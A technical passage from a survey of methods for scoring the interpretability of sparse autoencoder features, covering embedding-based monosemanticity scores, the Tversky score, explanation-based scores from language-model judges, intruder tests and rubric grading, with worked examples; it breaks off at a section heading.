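SemanticLens, a 2025 toolkit from Maximilian Dreyer and colleagues for searching and auditing a network's features, has separate measures for the two properties. Clarity is the plain average similarity of the examples. For polysemanticity, the program clusters the examples, averages the embeddings in each cluster and subtracts the similarity of those averages from 1. With two clusters of five images, the example works out as follows:

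| | Parrots and staplers | Beach |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Similarity within clusters | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Similarity between clusters | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Polysemanticity | 0.88 | 0.23 |

Polysemanticity isn't zero for the beach because each cluster average keeps some of what is peculiar to its five images. Real similarities also vary, and clustering picks the split that makes the groups most distinct, so there will be some gap even in a monosemantic feature's examples. The gap is stronger evidence of polysemanticity if it is clearly larger than the gap for features that people have judged to be monosemantic. Someone should also look at the clusters, because photographs and drawings of the Golden Gate Bridge could form two tight groups even though most people would call them one concept.

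A second meaning is even harder to detect when it is rare or weak. If nine of the ten images show parrots and one shows a stapler, the plain average rises to 0.66. Weighting by activation also raises the score when the second meaning is weak. If there are five of each, but the parrots have an activation of 1 and the staplers 0.3, the MonoSemanticity score is 0.51 instead of 0.41.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues describe two real cases from an SAE with 8,192 features. One feature responded most strongly to images of polar bears and ice, but its weaker activations included sports and food. Another responded most strongly to surgeons and operating rooms, and more weakly to shoes, X-rays and soccer. The two features ranked 426th and 392nd by MonoSemanticity score, both within about the top 5%. Calculating the score separately for strong, middling and weak activations would make such features easier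 to detect.

A low average can also mean that a concept is broad. Pach and colleagues trained an SAE on photographs of plants and animals, using a method that arranges features in nested groups, from a few general features to many specific ones. The average score was 0.06 in the most general group and 0.24 in the most specific. As with entropy scores, a feature for "animal" will score lower than one for "koala", though both are easy to understand.

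### Encoders that place everything close together

To interpret a similarity of 0.5, we need to know how similar unrelated inputs are. In some encoders, embeddings all point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy, so even random pairs have a high cosine similarity. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) measured the average similarity of images in three encoders. It was 0.07 for DINOv3, which learned from images alone, and 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP, which both learned from images and text.

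These differences affect the scores. The neurons that averaged 0.0135 in the preprint were scored with DINOv2 as the encoder. With a CLIP encoder, the same neurons averaged about 0.48.

A simple correction is to measure the average similarity $b$ of random inputs and rescale the score so that $b$ becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1:

$$S' = \frac{S-b}{1-b}$$

One of the preprint's SAEs had an average score of 0.23 with DINOv2 and 0.62 with CLIP. Using the neurons' averages as $b$ gives corrected scores of 0.22 and 0.27, which removes most of the apparent difference between the encoders. Subtracting the average embedding from every embedding before taking cosines has a similar effect. After either correction, the encoders can still differ on which images are alike.

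A mediocre MonoSemanticity score can look respectable without a baseline. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained several kinds of SAE on CLIP's activations, and two of them had average scores of 0.44 and 0.46 on ImageNet. In the SAE that scored 0.44, an average of 14% of the images that activated a feature belonged to the feature's most common class. In the other, the average was 0.2%, close to random for a collection with 1,000 classes. If CLIP also supplied the similarities, anisotropy would explain why the scores were so close, because unrelated images score about 0.46 in CLIP. Class labels are an imperfect check, since a feature for stripes would also cover many classes, but a difference this large should have shown up in the scores.

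Anisotropy does less harm when all the features in a comparison share one encoder. A constant added to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, and it mostly cancels out in the two-choice tests, which subtract one similarity from another. Anisotropy does the most harm when each model supplies its own embeddings. Filus and Pokuciński scored the SAEs for all three of their models that way, and CLIP came first in all 18 configurations.

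### Choosing an encoder

Using a model's own embeddings to score its features is also somewhat circular. An SAE feature is active when the model's activation vector points far enough in a certain direction, so the vectors of inputs that strongly activate the feature always share a component in that direction. Similarity in a different model's embedding space is better evidence that the inputs are alike. Pach and colleagues used DINOv2 embeddings to score CLIP's features for most of their results.

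Which examples count as similar also depends on the encoder. One trained on captions may place a photograph of a guitar near a drawing of one, while one trained on images alone may place the guitar near other brown, curved objects. A feature for a texture could therefore score as coherent with one encoder and incoherent with another. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues acknowledge that the MonoSemanticity score depends on the quality of the embeddings, and suggest combining several encoders. Reporting the score under two encoders is an easy way to find the features for which the choice of encoder matters.

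Text poses a further problem because a sentence encoder produces one vector for a whole passage, while a feature may be active on only one token. A feature for the word "however" will activate on passages about football, tax law and cooking. Their embeddings will be far apart, so the feature will score badly even though it is easy to understand. Features that respond to a passage's topic will score much better.

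Paulo and Belrose put double angle brackets around the active tokens, but they think an off-the-shelf encoder is unlikely to encode what the brackets mean. Consistent with this, when they used the method to distinguish a feature's activations in one decile from those in another, the AUROC was mostly close to 0.5, even for deciles that were far apart. Only the highest decile did better, at 0.64 to 0.70. They suspect that the surrounding text is similar across deciles and that most of the difference is in the active token. They also expect the method to underestimate how interpretable features are, and its scores agree with human judgments less well than a language model's do.

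Shorter passages would give the active token more influence but remove the context that makes its meaning clear. Another option is to use only the encoder's vector for the active token, but that vector still reflects some of the surrounding text. Images partly avoid this problem because a picture usually makes sense by itself. But an image encoder also represents the whole picture, and a feature for grass may be active on photographs of cows, golfers and picnics.

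### The Tversky score, which needs no encoder

Filus and Pokuciński address anisotropy by not using an encoder. Their Tversky Monosemanticity Score compares two images by the SAE features active on each. It is named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who described similarity in terms of the features two things share and the features only one of them has.

For each image $n$, the program lists the set $B_n$ of features whose activation is above their own average on the training data. It then compares the sets of two images with the Tversky index:

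$$T(B_n,B_m) = \frac{|B_n\cap B_m|}{|B_n\cap B_m| + \alpha|B_n\setminus B_m| + \beta|B_m\setminus B_n|}$$

The numerator counts the shared features, and the other two terms count the features found on only one of the images. Filus and Pokuciński set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1, which gives the Jaccard index, the number of shared features divided by the number found on either image. A feature's score is the average index over up to 1,000 random pairs of images on which it is active.

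For example, a feature for wings might be active on two bird pictures. The first also activates features for beaks, feathers and sky, and the second also activates features for beaks, feathers and branches. Counting wings, the pictures share three of five features, so the index is 0.6. An aeroplane picture that activates features for wings, sky, metal and engines shares only two of six with the first bird picture, so the index is 0.33. A wing feature that is active on both birds and aeroplanes will therefore score lower than one that is active only on birds.

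On SAEs for DINOv3, the least anisotropic of the three models, Tversky scores and MonoSemanticity scores ranked features similarly, with a Spearman correlation above 0.75 in 16 of 18 configurations. For CLIP, the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. The gap between models also narrowed, with CLIP first in 13 configurations and BLIP2 in five. These results are what one would expect if anisotropy had been inflating CLIP's MonoSemanticity scores, but they don't show which score is right when the two disagree.

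Filus and Pokuciński also tested whether the scores predict how well removing features works. For each SAE, they trained a simple classifier to recognise 100 kinds of image from the SAE's features, set the features that mattered most for one class to zero, and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. They then correlated the fall with the SAE's average score. When they removed four features at a time, the correlations were:

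| Model | Tversky score | MonoSemanticity score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The Tversky score was clearly better only for CLIP, and there neither correlation was statistically significant when 16 or more features were removed. Each correlation is based on just 18 SAEs, which differ in how many features can be active at once. SAEs that allowed fewer active features tended to have higher Tversky scores and larger drops in accuracy, so this limit may account for part of the correlation between the two.

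Some of the link between sparsity and the score is arithmetic. Any two images in a feature's comparison share at least that feature. If each image has ten active features and the two have nothing else in common, the index is 1/19, or 0.05. With 64 active features per image, it is 1/127, or 0.008. Average scores are small (0.084 for one DINOv3 SAE), so this difference makes comparisons between SAEs with different sparsity settings unreliable.

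The score also depends on the quality of the SAE's other features, because it is computed from them. Features that nearly always activate together will raise one another's scores, whether or not they mean anything. Filus and Pokuciński recommend also checking the variance of the embeddings, which again requires an encoder. The score also assumes that a concept tends to appear in similar surroundings. That is often true of beaks and feathers, but a feature for the colour red would be active on fire engines, roses and road signs, and would score low despite having one clear meaning.

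The Tversky score is still an average over pairs, so it can't distinguish two tight groups of examples from one loose theme. One DINOv3 feature active on islands and musical instruments scored 0.12, while another active on animals, textures, boats and food scored 0.05. Their MonoSemanticity scores were both around 0.3, but in the opposite order. The Tversky order seems more sensible, but neither feature is monosemantic, and Filus and Pokuciński did not test the score against human ratings.

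## Scoring a feature by how well a written explanation predicts it

Explanation-based scores start with a description of what a feature responds to. One language model writes the description, and another uses it to predict where the feature is active in new text. Entropy and embedding scores give a researcher a number but no such description.

### From activations to an explanation

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran ten million tokens of text through a language model and its SAE and recorded every activation. For each feature, they gave an explainer model 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. The explainer wrote a short description of the feature. A scorer model then received the description and a new set of examples without the activations.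 The same model can do both jobs, as Llama 3.1 70B did in most of these experiments.

In an SAE with 131,000 features, 15% were never active in the ten million tokens, so they had no activations to explain. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% were never active. An SAE's average score therefore covers only the features that the chosen text activates.

The choice of examples also affects the explanation. One feature responds to "buffer" but also to "buffet", "Buffy" and "history buffs". The explainer described a buffer that separates or protects things when it saw only the strongest examples. It also mentioned "buff" and "Buffy" when it saw a random sample of activating examples. When the scorer had to pick out activating passages, it was right 93% of the time with the broader description and 74% with the narrower one.

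### Simulation

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first of these scores. GPT-4 wrote explanations for neurons in GPT-2 and then "simulated" each neuron by using its explanation to predict its activation on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true and predicted activations.

Suppose a feature has activations of 0, 8, 0, 0 and 0 on the five words "My parrot likes ripe figs". The scorer predicts 0, 9, 0, 0 and 6 from the explanation "animals and food", which gives a correlation of 0.79 with the real activations. It predicts 0, 9, 0, 0 and 0 from the explanation "parrots", which gives a correlation of 1. Predicting 9 instead of 8 doesn't lower the correlation, because correlation ignores scale.

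Most of the GPT-2 explanations scored poorly, according to OpenAI's announcement of the method. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes a more direct test by Bills and colleagues, who replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2's output changed, compared with replacing them with the neuron's average. This took a lot of computation, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

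Even the correlation is expensive to compute, because the scorer must produce a number for every token. In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, measured how many tokens it takes to test an explanation on five examples. Simulation used about 24,000 prompt tokens and 1,600 output tokens, while asking for one yes-or-no answer per example used about 780 prompt tokens and 12 output tokens. At the prices of the time, scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini would cost $4,700 by simulation and $125 by yes-or-no answers. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it would cost $96,000 by simulation and $2,540 by yes-or-no answers. These figures cover only five examples per feature, so a test with 200 examples would cost about 40 times as much.

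Simulation also tends to favour explanations that are too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". If the test text has as many inactive occurrences of "stop" as active ones, the explanation "the word 'stop'" gets a correlation of about 0.70. But researchers usually run simulation on a mixture of strongly activating passages and random ones, and few random passages contain "stop". With ten active occurrences and one inactive, the correlation rises to 0.95.

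*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) defines simulation as a prediction for each token, but the prompt printed in the paper asks for one number per text. Reading the prompts is therefore important when comparing simulation scores.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation should work as a yes-or-no classifier. An SAE feature is at zero on nearly all text, so most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it is active rather than how strongly. A scorer that correctly predicts whether the feature is active therefore captures most of that variation.

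In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and picks the ones that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones, and showed the scorer five shuffled passages at a time. Because weak activations count as much as strong ones, an explanation that fits only the strongest examples scores lower. The scorer doesn't have to find the active token, so an explanation that describes the kind of text in which the feature occurs can score well even if it is wrong about which token activates the feature.

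Fuzzing tests whether an explanation identifies the tokens on which a feature activates. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. EleutherAI's first version used 70 activating passages per feature, with the active tokens marked in 50 and randomly chosen inactive tokens marked in the other 20. Since the feature is active somewhere in all 70, this version can't detect when an explanation omits necessary context. For a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word 'stop'" would get a perfect score, because every "stop" in the test follows one of those words.

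Plain accuracy would be a poor way to report this test. A scorer that approves every passage is right on 50 out of 70, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy is only 0.5. EleutherAI found that its scorer almost entirely failed to recognise the wrongly marked passages.

Detection and fuzzing are most useful together. An explanation that names the right token but misses the context tends to score well on fuzzing but worse on detection, especially if the token is common.

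### Comparing the explanation with the passages

A method that takes less compute replaces the large language model scorer with an encoder. The encoder turns the explanation and the test passages into vectors, and a program ranks the passages by their cosine similarity to the explanation. The score is the AUROC of that ranking. Unlike the embedding scores in the previous section, this score compares the passages with the explanation rather than with one another. Paulo and colleagues used an encoder with 400 million parameters and found that using one with 7 billion made little difference.

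They also tried surprisal scoring, which measures how much the explanation helps a language model predict the passage itself. For a passage $x$ and explanation $z$, the program calculates

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

where $z_0$ is the uninformative description "Various unrelated sentences". A good explanation should help more on activating passages, and the score is again an AUROC.

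These methods measure somewhat different things. Across 600 features, the Spearman correlation with simulation was 0.70 for fuzzing, 0.44 for detection, 0.33 for embedding the explanation and 0.20 for surprisal. Embedding and surprisal correlated better with detection, at 0.71 and 0.62. The scores divide roughly into those that depend on the exact token (simulation and fuzzing) and those that depend on the whole passage (detection, embedding and surprisal).

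### Purity

Detection uses the explanation to predict the activations. Purity, from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, uses the activations to predict where the explanation applies. A language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (clearly). The program discards the passages rated 1, ranks the rest by the feature's activation and calculates the average precision:

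$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

Here $r_j$ and $p_j$ are the recall and precision when the program counts only the top $j$ passages as positive. Suppose six passages remain, ranked from strongest to weakest activation, and only the first, second and fourth fit the concept. Precision at those three ranks is 1, 1 and 0.75, so the purity is 0.92.

Strong activations outside the described concept lower the purity, so purity is useful for finding polysemantic features. Puri and colleagues measured it for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that already had simulation scores. Many neurons with high simulation scores had low purity, and the top 10% by simulation score had lower average purity than the whole sample.

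Puri and colleagues add a measure called clarity. A language model writes new passages from the explanation alone, and clarity is high if those passages activate the feature more than ordinary text does. In their example, a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" has the explanation "belt". Purity was high because strongly activating passages do mention belts, but the new passages about belts didn't activate the feature, so clarity was low. Clarity is therefore a good check for explanations that are too broad.

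The printed formula for clarity needs a correction before anyone uses it on SAE features:

$$\left|\,2\,\frac{\text{pairs in which the written passage has the higher activation}}{\text{all pairs}} - 1\,\right|$$

If the feature is zero on every passage, no written passage activates it more than an ordinary one does, so the formula gives $|0-1| = 1$, a perfect score for a useless explanation. Counting each tie as half a win gives 0. Puri and colleagues report low clarity scores for many SAE features, which suggests that their program handles ties properly.

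| Score | What the scorer does | Level | Cost | What it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | predicts every token's activation | token | highest | broad explanations, if the test text has few near misses |
| Detection | picks the activating passages | passage | low | broad explanations, if the non-activating passages are random |
| Fuzzing | judges whether the right tokens have marks | token | low | explanations that name the token but ignore its context |
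| Embedding the explanation | ranks passages by similarity to it | passage | lowest | broad explanations, and topics over single words |
| Purity | rates how well each passage fits | passage | low | varies with the share of passages that fit |

### Two standard set-ups

Many researchers now use existing software instead of writing their own tests. EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability* documents delphi, the library that grew out of work by Paulo and colleagues. Its example command records activations over ten million tokens, uses a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B to write the explanations, and scores them by detection. It reports a confusion matrix, which counts each kind of error separately, so users can see whether an explanation is too broad or too narrow.

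Users of delphi can also request "hard negatives", non-activating passages that resemble the activating ones. The library turns both kinds of passage into vectors with a small encoder and searches for the closest matches. When this option is on, the explainer also receives some of the hard negatives, which should make it less likely to describe things that don't affect the feature's activation.

SAEBench, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) built to compare SAEs, uses a form of detection with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The explainer sees the passages with the highest activations and others sampled in proportion to activation. The later paper, *SAEBench* (2025), describes the test for each feature, which uses two of the strongest passages, two more sampled in proportion to activation, and ten random ones. The score is the share of these 14 passages that the judge classifies correctly.

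If none of the ten random passages activates the feature, a judge that always answers "no" scores 10 out of 14, or 0.71, on SAEBench. A SAEBench score of 0.75 is therefore barely better than that baseline, while a balanced accuracy of 0.75 is halfway between chance and a perfect score. Each passage changes the SAEBench score by about 0.07, so the score is coarse for a single feature and more useful as an average over many. The four activating passages mostly contain strong activations, so the test provides little information about weak ones. Van der Ben and colleagues found that choices like these affect scores more than the type of SAE does.

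### How the negatives decide the score

The non-activating passages, or negatives, can matter more than the explanation. Suppose a feature is active only on the word "parrot" and its explanation is "animals". Every activating passage mentions an animal, so a scorer that makes no mistakes recognises all of them. If 2% of the negatives also mention animals, the scorer correctly excludes the other 98%, and the balanced accuracy is

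$$\frac{1 + 0.98}{2} = 0.99$$

If 90% of the negatives are about other animals, it is

$$\frac{1 + 0.10}{2} = 0.55$$

Both tests use the same feature and the same explanation, "animals". The accurate explanation, "parrots", would score 1 in both, which is 0.01 higher than "animals" with random negatives and 0.45 higher with hard ones.

A small sample may not show even the difference of 0.01. With ten random negatives, as in SAEBench, there is an 82% chance that none of them mentions an animal, in which case "animals" gets a perfect score. With 100 random negatives, the chance falls to 13%.

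An explanation that is too narrow loses points whatever the negatives are. Suppose "pet parrots" covers only 30% of the activating passages. Its balanced accuracy is 0.65 in both tests, so with random negatives it loses 35 times as much as "animals". An explainer tuned for high scores with random negatives will therefore learn to write explanations that are too broad.

Purity doesn't solve the problem. If a feature is active on ten passages about parrots and at zero on 100 others, the purity of the explanation "animals" depends on how many of the 100 mention other animals. It is 0.85 if two do, 0.59 if ten do, and 0.92 if 90 do. The last score is high because almost every passage fits the explanation, so even a random ranking would have a precision of 0.91. A purity score is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the share of passages that fit.

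The best source of negatives depends on the feature. A similarity search like delphi's works well for topics, since passages about other animals resemble passages about parrots. It is less suitable for the "stop" feature, whose activating passages can be about anything. The search would return passages on the same subjects, many of them without the word "stop". Inactive passages that contain the feature's usual tokens would be a better test. EleutherAI also tried passages that activate features with similar directions in the SAE, but such features are often active together, and its method didn't fully account for this.

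### Bad feature, bad explanation or weak scorer

A low score alone doesn't show whether the feature has no clear pattern, the explainer described the pattern badly, or the scorer misapplied a good description.

Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in a late layer of Gemma-2-9B that responds to descriptions of food, often with leftovers. When the explainer was given a random sample of the feature's activating examples, it wrote about words that come before or after prepositions and articles. The detection accuracy of that explanation was 0.54, close to guessing. When it was given the strongest examples, it described the food, and the accuracy was 0.89. For the "buffer" feature, the random sample had produced the better explanation, so neither way of choosing examples is reliable for every feature.

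They also varied the explainer and the scorer on a set of more than 500 features, using a large and a small version of Llama 3.1:

| Explainer | Scorer | Median detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 70B | 70B | 0.74 |
| 8B | 70B | 0.70 |
| 70B | 8B | 0.69 |
| 8B | 8B | 0.67 |

Random explanations scored 0.51, so with the smaller scorer, good explanations lost about a fifth of their advantage over random ones. Purity has the same weakness because it relies on a model's ratings. Puri and colleagues used GPT-4o's ratings as the standard. GPT-4o mini matched 79% of GPT-4o's ratings of 2, and the smallest model they tried matched 21%.

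More effort on the explanation can raise the score of an unchanged feature. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that proposes competing explanations and tests them with specially written prompts. Its explanations were better than ones written in a single attempt. But in *Automating interpretability with agents*, an agent only matched delphi's scores, and human experts with all the tools on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, scored lower than both. The experts may have written descriptions that are harder for a scorer to apply, since it would be odd if they understood the features less well than a model that saw a few dozen snippets. EleutherAI makes a similar point about its own human explanations, which people didn't write with detection or fuzzing in mind.

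The confound matters when researchers compare SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found that wider SAEs, which have more features, got clearly better scores for automated interpretability. Paulo and colleagues also found higher detection accuracy for an SAE with 131,000 features than for one with 16,000 (0.74 against 0.70). But Puri and colleagues found that going from 16,000 to 65,000 features lowered average clarity from 0.57 to 0.46 and purity from 0.69 to 0.66. They suspect that wider SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes each feature harder to describe exactly. The parrot example suggests that the other tests didn't detect this because they used random negatives, which let an inexact description of a narrow feature score almost as well as an exact one.

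Using several scores can help show whether the feature or the explanation is at fault. Low clarity with high purity, as in the "belt" case, suggests a decent feature with an imprecise explanation. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features like this. If clarity is high and purity is low, the explanation has probably captured only one of several things the feature responds to. Another useful check is to have a stronger model explain and score a sample of the low-scoring features again. If their scores rise, the features weren't the problem.

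Some features will score badly with any explainer because the pattern they respond to, like the graphical ones mentioned earlier, is easy to recognise but hard to put into words. Others depend on more context than the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token examples to be too short for features that respond to longer stretches of text.

A polysemantic feature can also score high. For example, the explanation "the words 'taxis' and 'bishop'" perfectly predicts a feature that is active on those two words. Puri and colleagues accept this because they want to know whether the description is accurate, not whether the feature has one meaning. Paulo and colleagues instructed their explainer not to list possible explanations, so the same feature would probably score lower in their pipeline. A high explanation-based score is therefore direct evidence that a feature can be described,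 but only indirect evidence that it is monosemantic.

There are good reasons to penalise features that nobody can describe. People who use features usually work from the descriptions. A researcher who searches a million features for ones related to deception reads labels, and a feature whose label doesn't predict its activations on new text is of little use, however coherent its examples look. The test also catches explanations that merely sound plausible. These reasons are convincing when the score is used to choose which labelled features to trust, but much weaker when it is used to decide which SAE has learned better features, because then the explainer's limitations lower the SAE's score.

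### Scoring a feature's effect on the output

All the explanation-based scores so far measure how well an explanation predicts which inputs activate a feature. Some features are easier to explain by what they cause the model to write. EleutherAI describes one that was active on assorted function words and punctuation marks. The explainer found no pattern in them, but the tokens the feature promoted were "her", "she", "herself" and other female pronouns. The feature probably activates where such a pronoun is likely to come next. To predict that from the input, a scorer would have to work out what the studied model is about to write.

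Paulo and colleagues designed intervention scoring for such features. They take passages that activate the feature and cut each one off at the first token where it is active. The model then continues the passage twice, once normally and once with the feature turned up. The explainer sees which next tokens became more likely and describes what the feature promotes. The score measures how much more probable the scorer finds that description after reading the altered continuation:

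$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

If the scorer gives the description "numbers" a probability of 0.02 after the normal text and 0.10 after the altered text, that pair contributes $\ln 5$, or 1.6. The score is an average over 30 passages.

Turning a feature up far enough can make the model repeat one word, which is easy to describe. Scores are therefore comparable only between interventions of equal strength. Paulo and colleagues measure strength as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention, and they adjust each feature until the divergence reaches a chosen value.

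When interventions were equally strong, SAE features scored higher than random directions, and many features with poor input-based scores had effects that were easy to describe. For example, one feature promotes words about reputation but has a detection accuracy of only 0.6. Intervention scores were lower in early layers than in later ones, probably because later layers are closer to the output. A low intervention score in an early layer is therefore weak evidence against a feature.

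The corresponding measure in *FADE* is faithfulness. A program multiplies the feature's activation by several factors, and a language model judges what share of the resulting texts express the described concept. If $R_0$ is the share with the feature set to zero and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any factor, then

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}$$

With shares of 5% and 24%, faithfulness is 0.20. Because the score uses the best of several factors, chance variation can only raise it, so values near zero need a comparison with random directions. The measure also misses features that suppress a concept and doesn't account for whether the altered text still makes sense.

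Puri and colleagues found average faithfulness of about 0.17 for SAE features and 0.01 for neurons in the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Descriptions written from the tokens a feature promotes had higher faithfulness than descriptions written from activating examples (0.29 compared with 0.21), but lower clarity (0.38 compared with 0.57). A single description often can't score well on both measures, so a researcher may need to write and score two.

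Input-based scores are poor predictors of which SAEs are good for steering (changing a model's behaviour by turning features up). *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compared the SAEBench interpretability scores of 90 SAEs with how well their features steered the model. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.30, so the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When the comparison included only the features best for steering, the correlation was about zero.

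## Asking a language model to judge the examples directly

An explanation-based score falls when the explainer misses a pattern in the examples. To avoid this, a researcher can skip the explanation and ask a language model about the examples directly.

### Intruder detection step by step

The intruder test that Paulo and Belrose did by hand also works with a language model as the judge. For one feature, the steps are:

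1. Collect 32-token passages that activate the feature and divide them into deciles by activation strength.
2. Choose a decile at random and draw four passages from it.
3. Draw a fifth passage, the intruder, that activates some other feature but not this one.
4. Mark the active tokens in the four passages. In the intruder, mark randomly chosen tokens, as many as the four passages have on average, rounded down.
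5. Put the five passages in a numbered list in random order, after a few solved examples with invented text, and ask the model for the intruder's number.
6. Repeat in a fresh context each time, calculate the accuracy for each decile and average over the deciles.

People averaged 64% in the 2026 version of the study, which covered 105 features, but guessing alone would average 20%. If people saw the pattern in some puzzles and guessed in the rest, they saw it in 55% of the puzzles, because 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.64. Scores varied widely between features, with a third above 80% and one in seven below 30%.

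Paulo and Belrose treat a feature as probably uninterpretable if it scores 20% or less. That cut-off is too low for a single feature. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 50 puzzles per feature, and a judge that only guesses would score above 20% about 42% of the time. It would score above 30% only about 3% of the time, so 30% is a safer cut-off. Fifty puzzles also leave only about five per decile, too few to tell how the judge's accuracy on one feature changes with activation strength.

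The judge has to be a capable model. Scores from several large models track human scores closely, but Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time. A low score from a small model is therefore weak evidence that a feature is uninterpretable.

The marks could also reveal the intruder. Many features are active on several tokens in a passage, sometimes adjacent ones, while the intruder's marks fall at random. A judge might pick the passage with scattered marks without understanding the text. Copying the spacing of the marks from an activating passage to the intruder would remove this clue.

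### A shared theme or only a shared topic

The table shows two puzzles, using short fragments instead of full passages, with the marked tokens in bold. The first adapts an illustration by Paulo and Belrose, and the second is invented.

| | Units of measurement | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2000 **kg** of steel | fold in **the** egg whites |
| 2 | 10 **tons** of wheat | bake **until** golden |
| 3 | the dog was **walking** | the striker **scored** twice |
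| 4 | 2 **g** of sand | season **with** salt |
| 5 | 10 **days** since | slice two **large** onions |

The intruder is number 3 in both puzzles. In the first, the passages are about steel, wheat, sand and time, so their topics don't help. The judge has to notice that the marked tokens are all units. In the second, the marked tokens have nothing obvious in common, but four passages come from recipes and one from a football report. The judge can answer correctly without knowing why the feature is active on "until" and "with".

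If 5% of intruders came from recipes, a judge that relied only on topic would still be right 96% of the time. That score is fair for a feature that is active throughout recipes, but misleading for one that responds to something much narrower within them. Drawing the intruder from another recipe would distinguish these two kinds of feature. The accuracy of a judge that relied on topic would fall to 20%, while the units feature would still score well after the equivalent change, because a passage about steel with no units would still stand out. Examples that share a style, such as legal or conversational prose, cause the same problem and need an intruder in that style.

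### From strong activations to weak ones

Accuracy was up to 20% higher on the strongest decile of activations than on the weakest, but it was well above chance even on the weakest. This held for the people and Llama 3.1 70B, which judged 1,800 features. For features with overall scores above 80%, accuracy stayed above 75% in the low deciles, while it dropped more sharply for less interpretable features. Weak activations are therefore not just noise, at least for the clearest features.

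High accuracy in every decile doesn't show that a feature has only one meaning. If a feature is equally active on "taxis" and "bishop", a judge can score well by always picking a passage that matches no other. In half of the puzzles, the four activating passages split four to none or two to two, so the intruder is the only unmatched passage. In the other half, they split three to one, so the judge has to guess between two unmatched passages. The overall accuracy is 75%, well above the human average. With three equally common meanings, it is still 56%.

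The result is worse if the strong activations are all on "taxis" and the weak ones all on "bishop". Each puzzle takes its four activating passages from the same decile, so it contains only one of the two words, and the feature could score 100% in every decile.

A variant of the test can detect this by using five passages that all activate the feature, with the intruder drawn from a different decile from the other four. Paulo and Belrose reasoned that if a feature is monosemantic and simply on or off, its strong and weak examples should look alike, so accuracy should stay near 20%. If the feature instead measures the degree of something, distant deciles should be easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones, and it shouldn't matter which decile supplies the intruder.

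Llama 3.1 70B judged 3,700 features this way, and the results matched neither prediction. It found a weak intruder among four of the strongest examples 51% of the time, but found a strong intruder among four weak examples only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When the four examples were weak, it almost never did better than chance, whichever decile the intruder came from.

One likely reason for the 13% is that only some weak examples fit the feature's main theme. Suppose two of the four fit and two don't. The strong intruder also fits the theme, so it looks typical, and the judge picks one of the two misfits.

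These results rule out the idea that most features are both monosemantic and simply on or off, but they don't show which part is wrong. The Golden Gate feature responds strongly to the bridge and weakly to other landmarks, so its weak examples would stand out, although most people would say it has one meaning. A feature that responds strongly to taxis and weakly to bishops would produce the same result. Someone has to read the weak examples to tell which kind of feature it is.

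### Scoring with a rubric

Instead of setting a puzzle, a researcher can ask a model for a grade. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, did this to evaluate an SAE that takes its training activations from several layers, choosing for each token the layer that matters most to the prediction. GPT-4o saw a feature's strongest activating contexts, with the token and activation listed for each. It first had to decide what mainly triggers the feature:

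- A: one word or a family of related forms
- B: one concept expressed in different words
- C: a role in the context, such as contrast or causation
- D: punctuation, numbers, function words, fragments or noise

The model then gave a score from 1 to 5. A clear pattern with no exceptions earns 5, one or two exceptions reduce it to 4, and "quite a few" reduce it to 3. A broad theme without structure earns 2, and no pattern earns 1. The rule for a score of 2 keeps vague themes from scoring well. If the model follows it, the recipe feature with unrelated marked tokens gets a 2, though it could do very well in an intruder test.

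The score is separate from the trigger type, so a feature that responds only to commas can get a 5. In a sample of 100 features, GPT-4o assigned 23 to type D. Any report of an average score should therefore include the share of features of each type.

The rubric also includes no non-activating examples. Zeng and colleagues describe a feature that responds to "act", "acting" and "acted". If it were inactive on half of the occurrences of those words, the judge could not detect this.

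The grades cluster near the top of the scale, with the four best methods averaging between 4.15 and 4.44, partly because the researchers had already excluded features with weak activations or fewer than four active contexts. Small differences between these averages are hard to interpret, especially when each average comes from 100 features.

### Choosing between two sets of images

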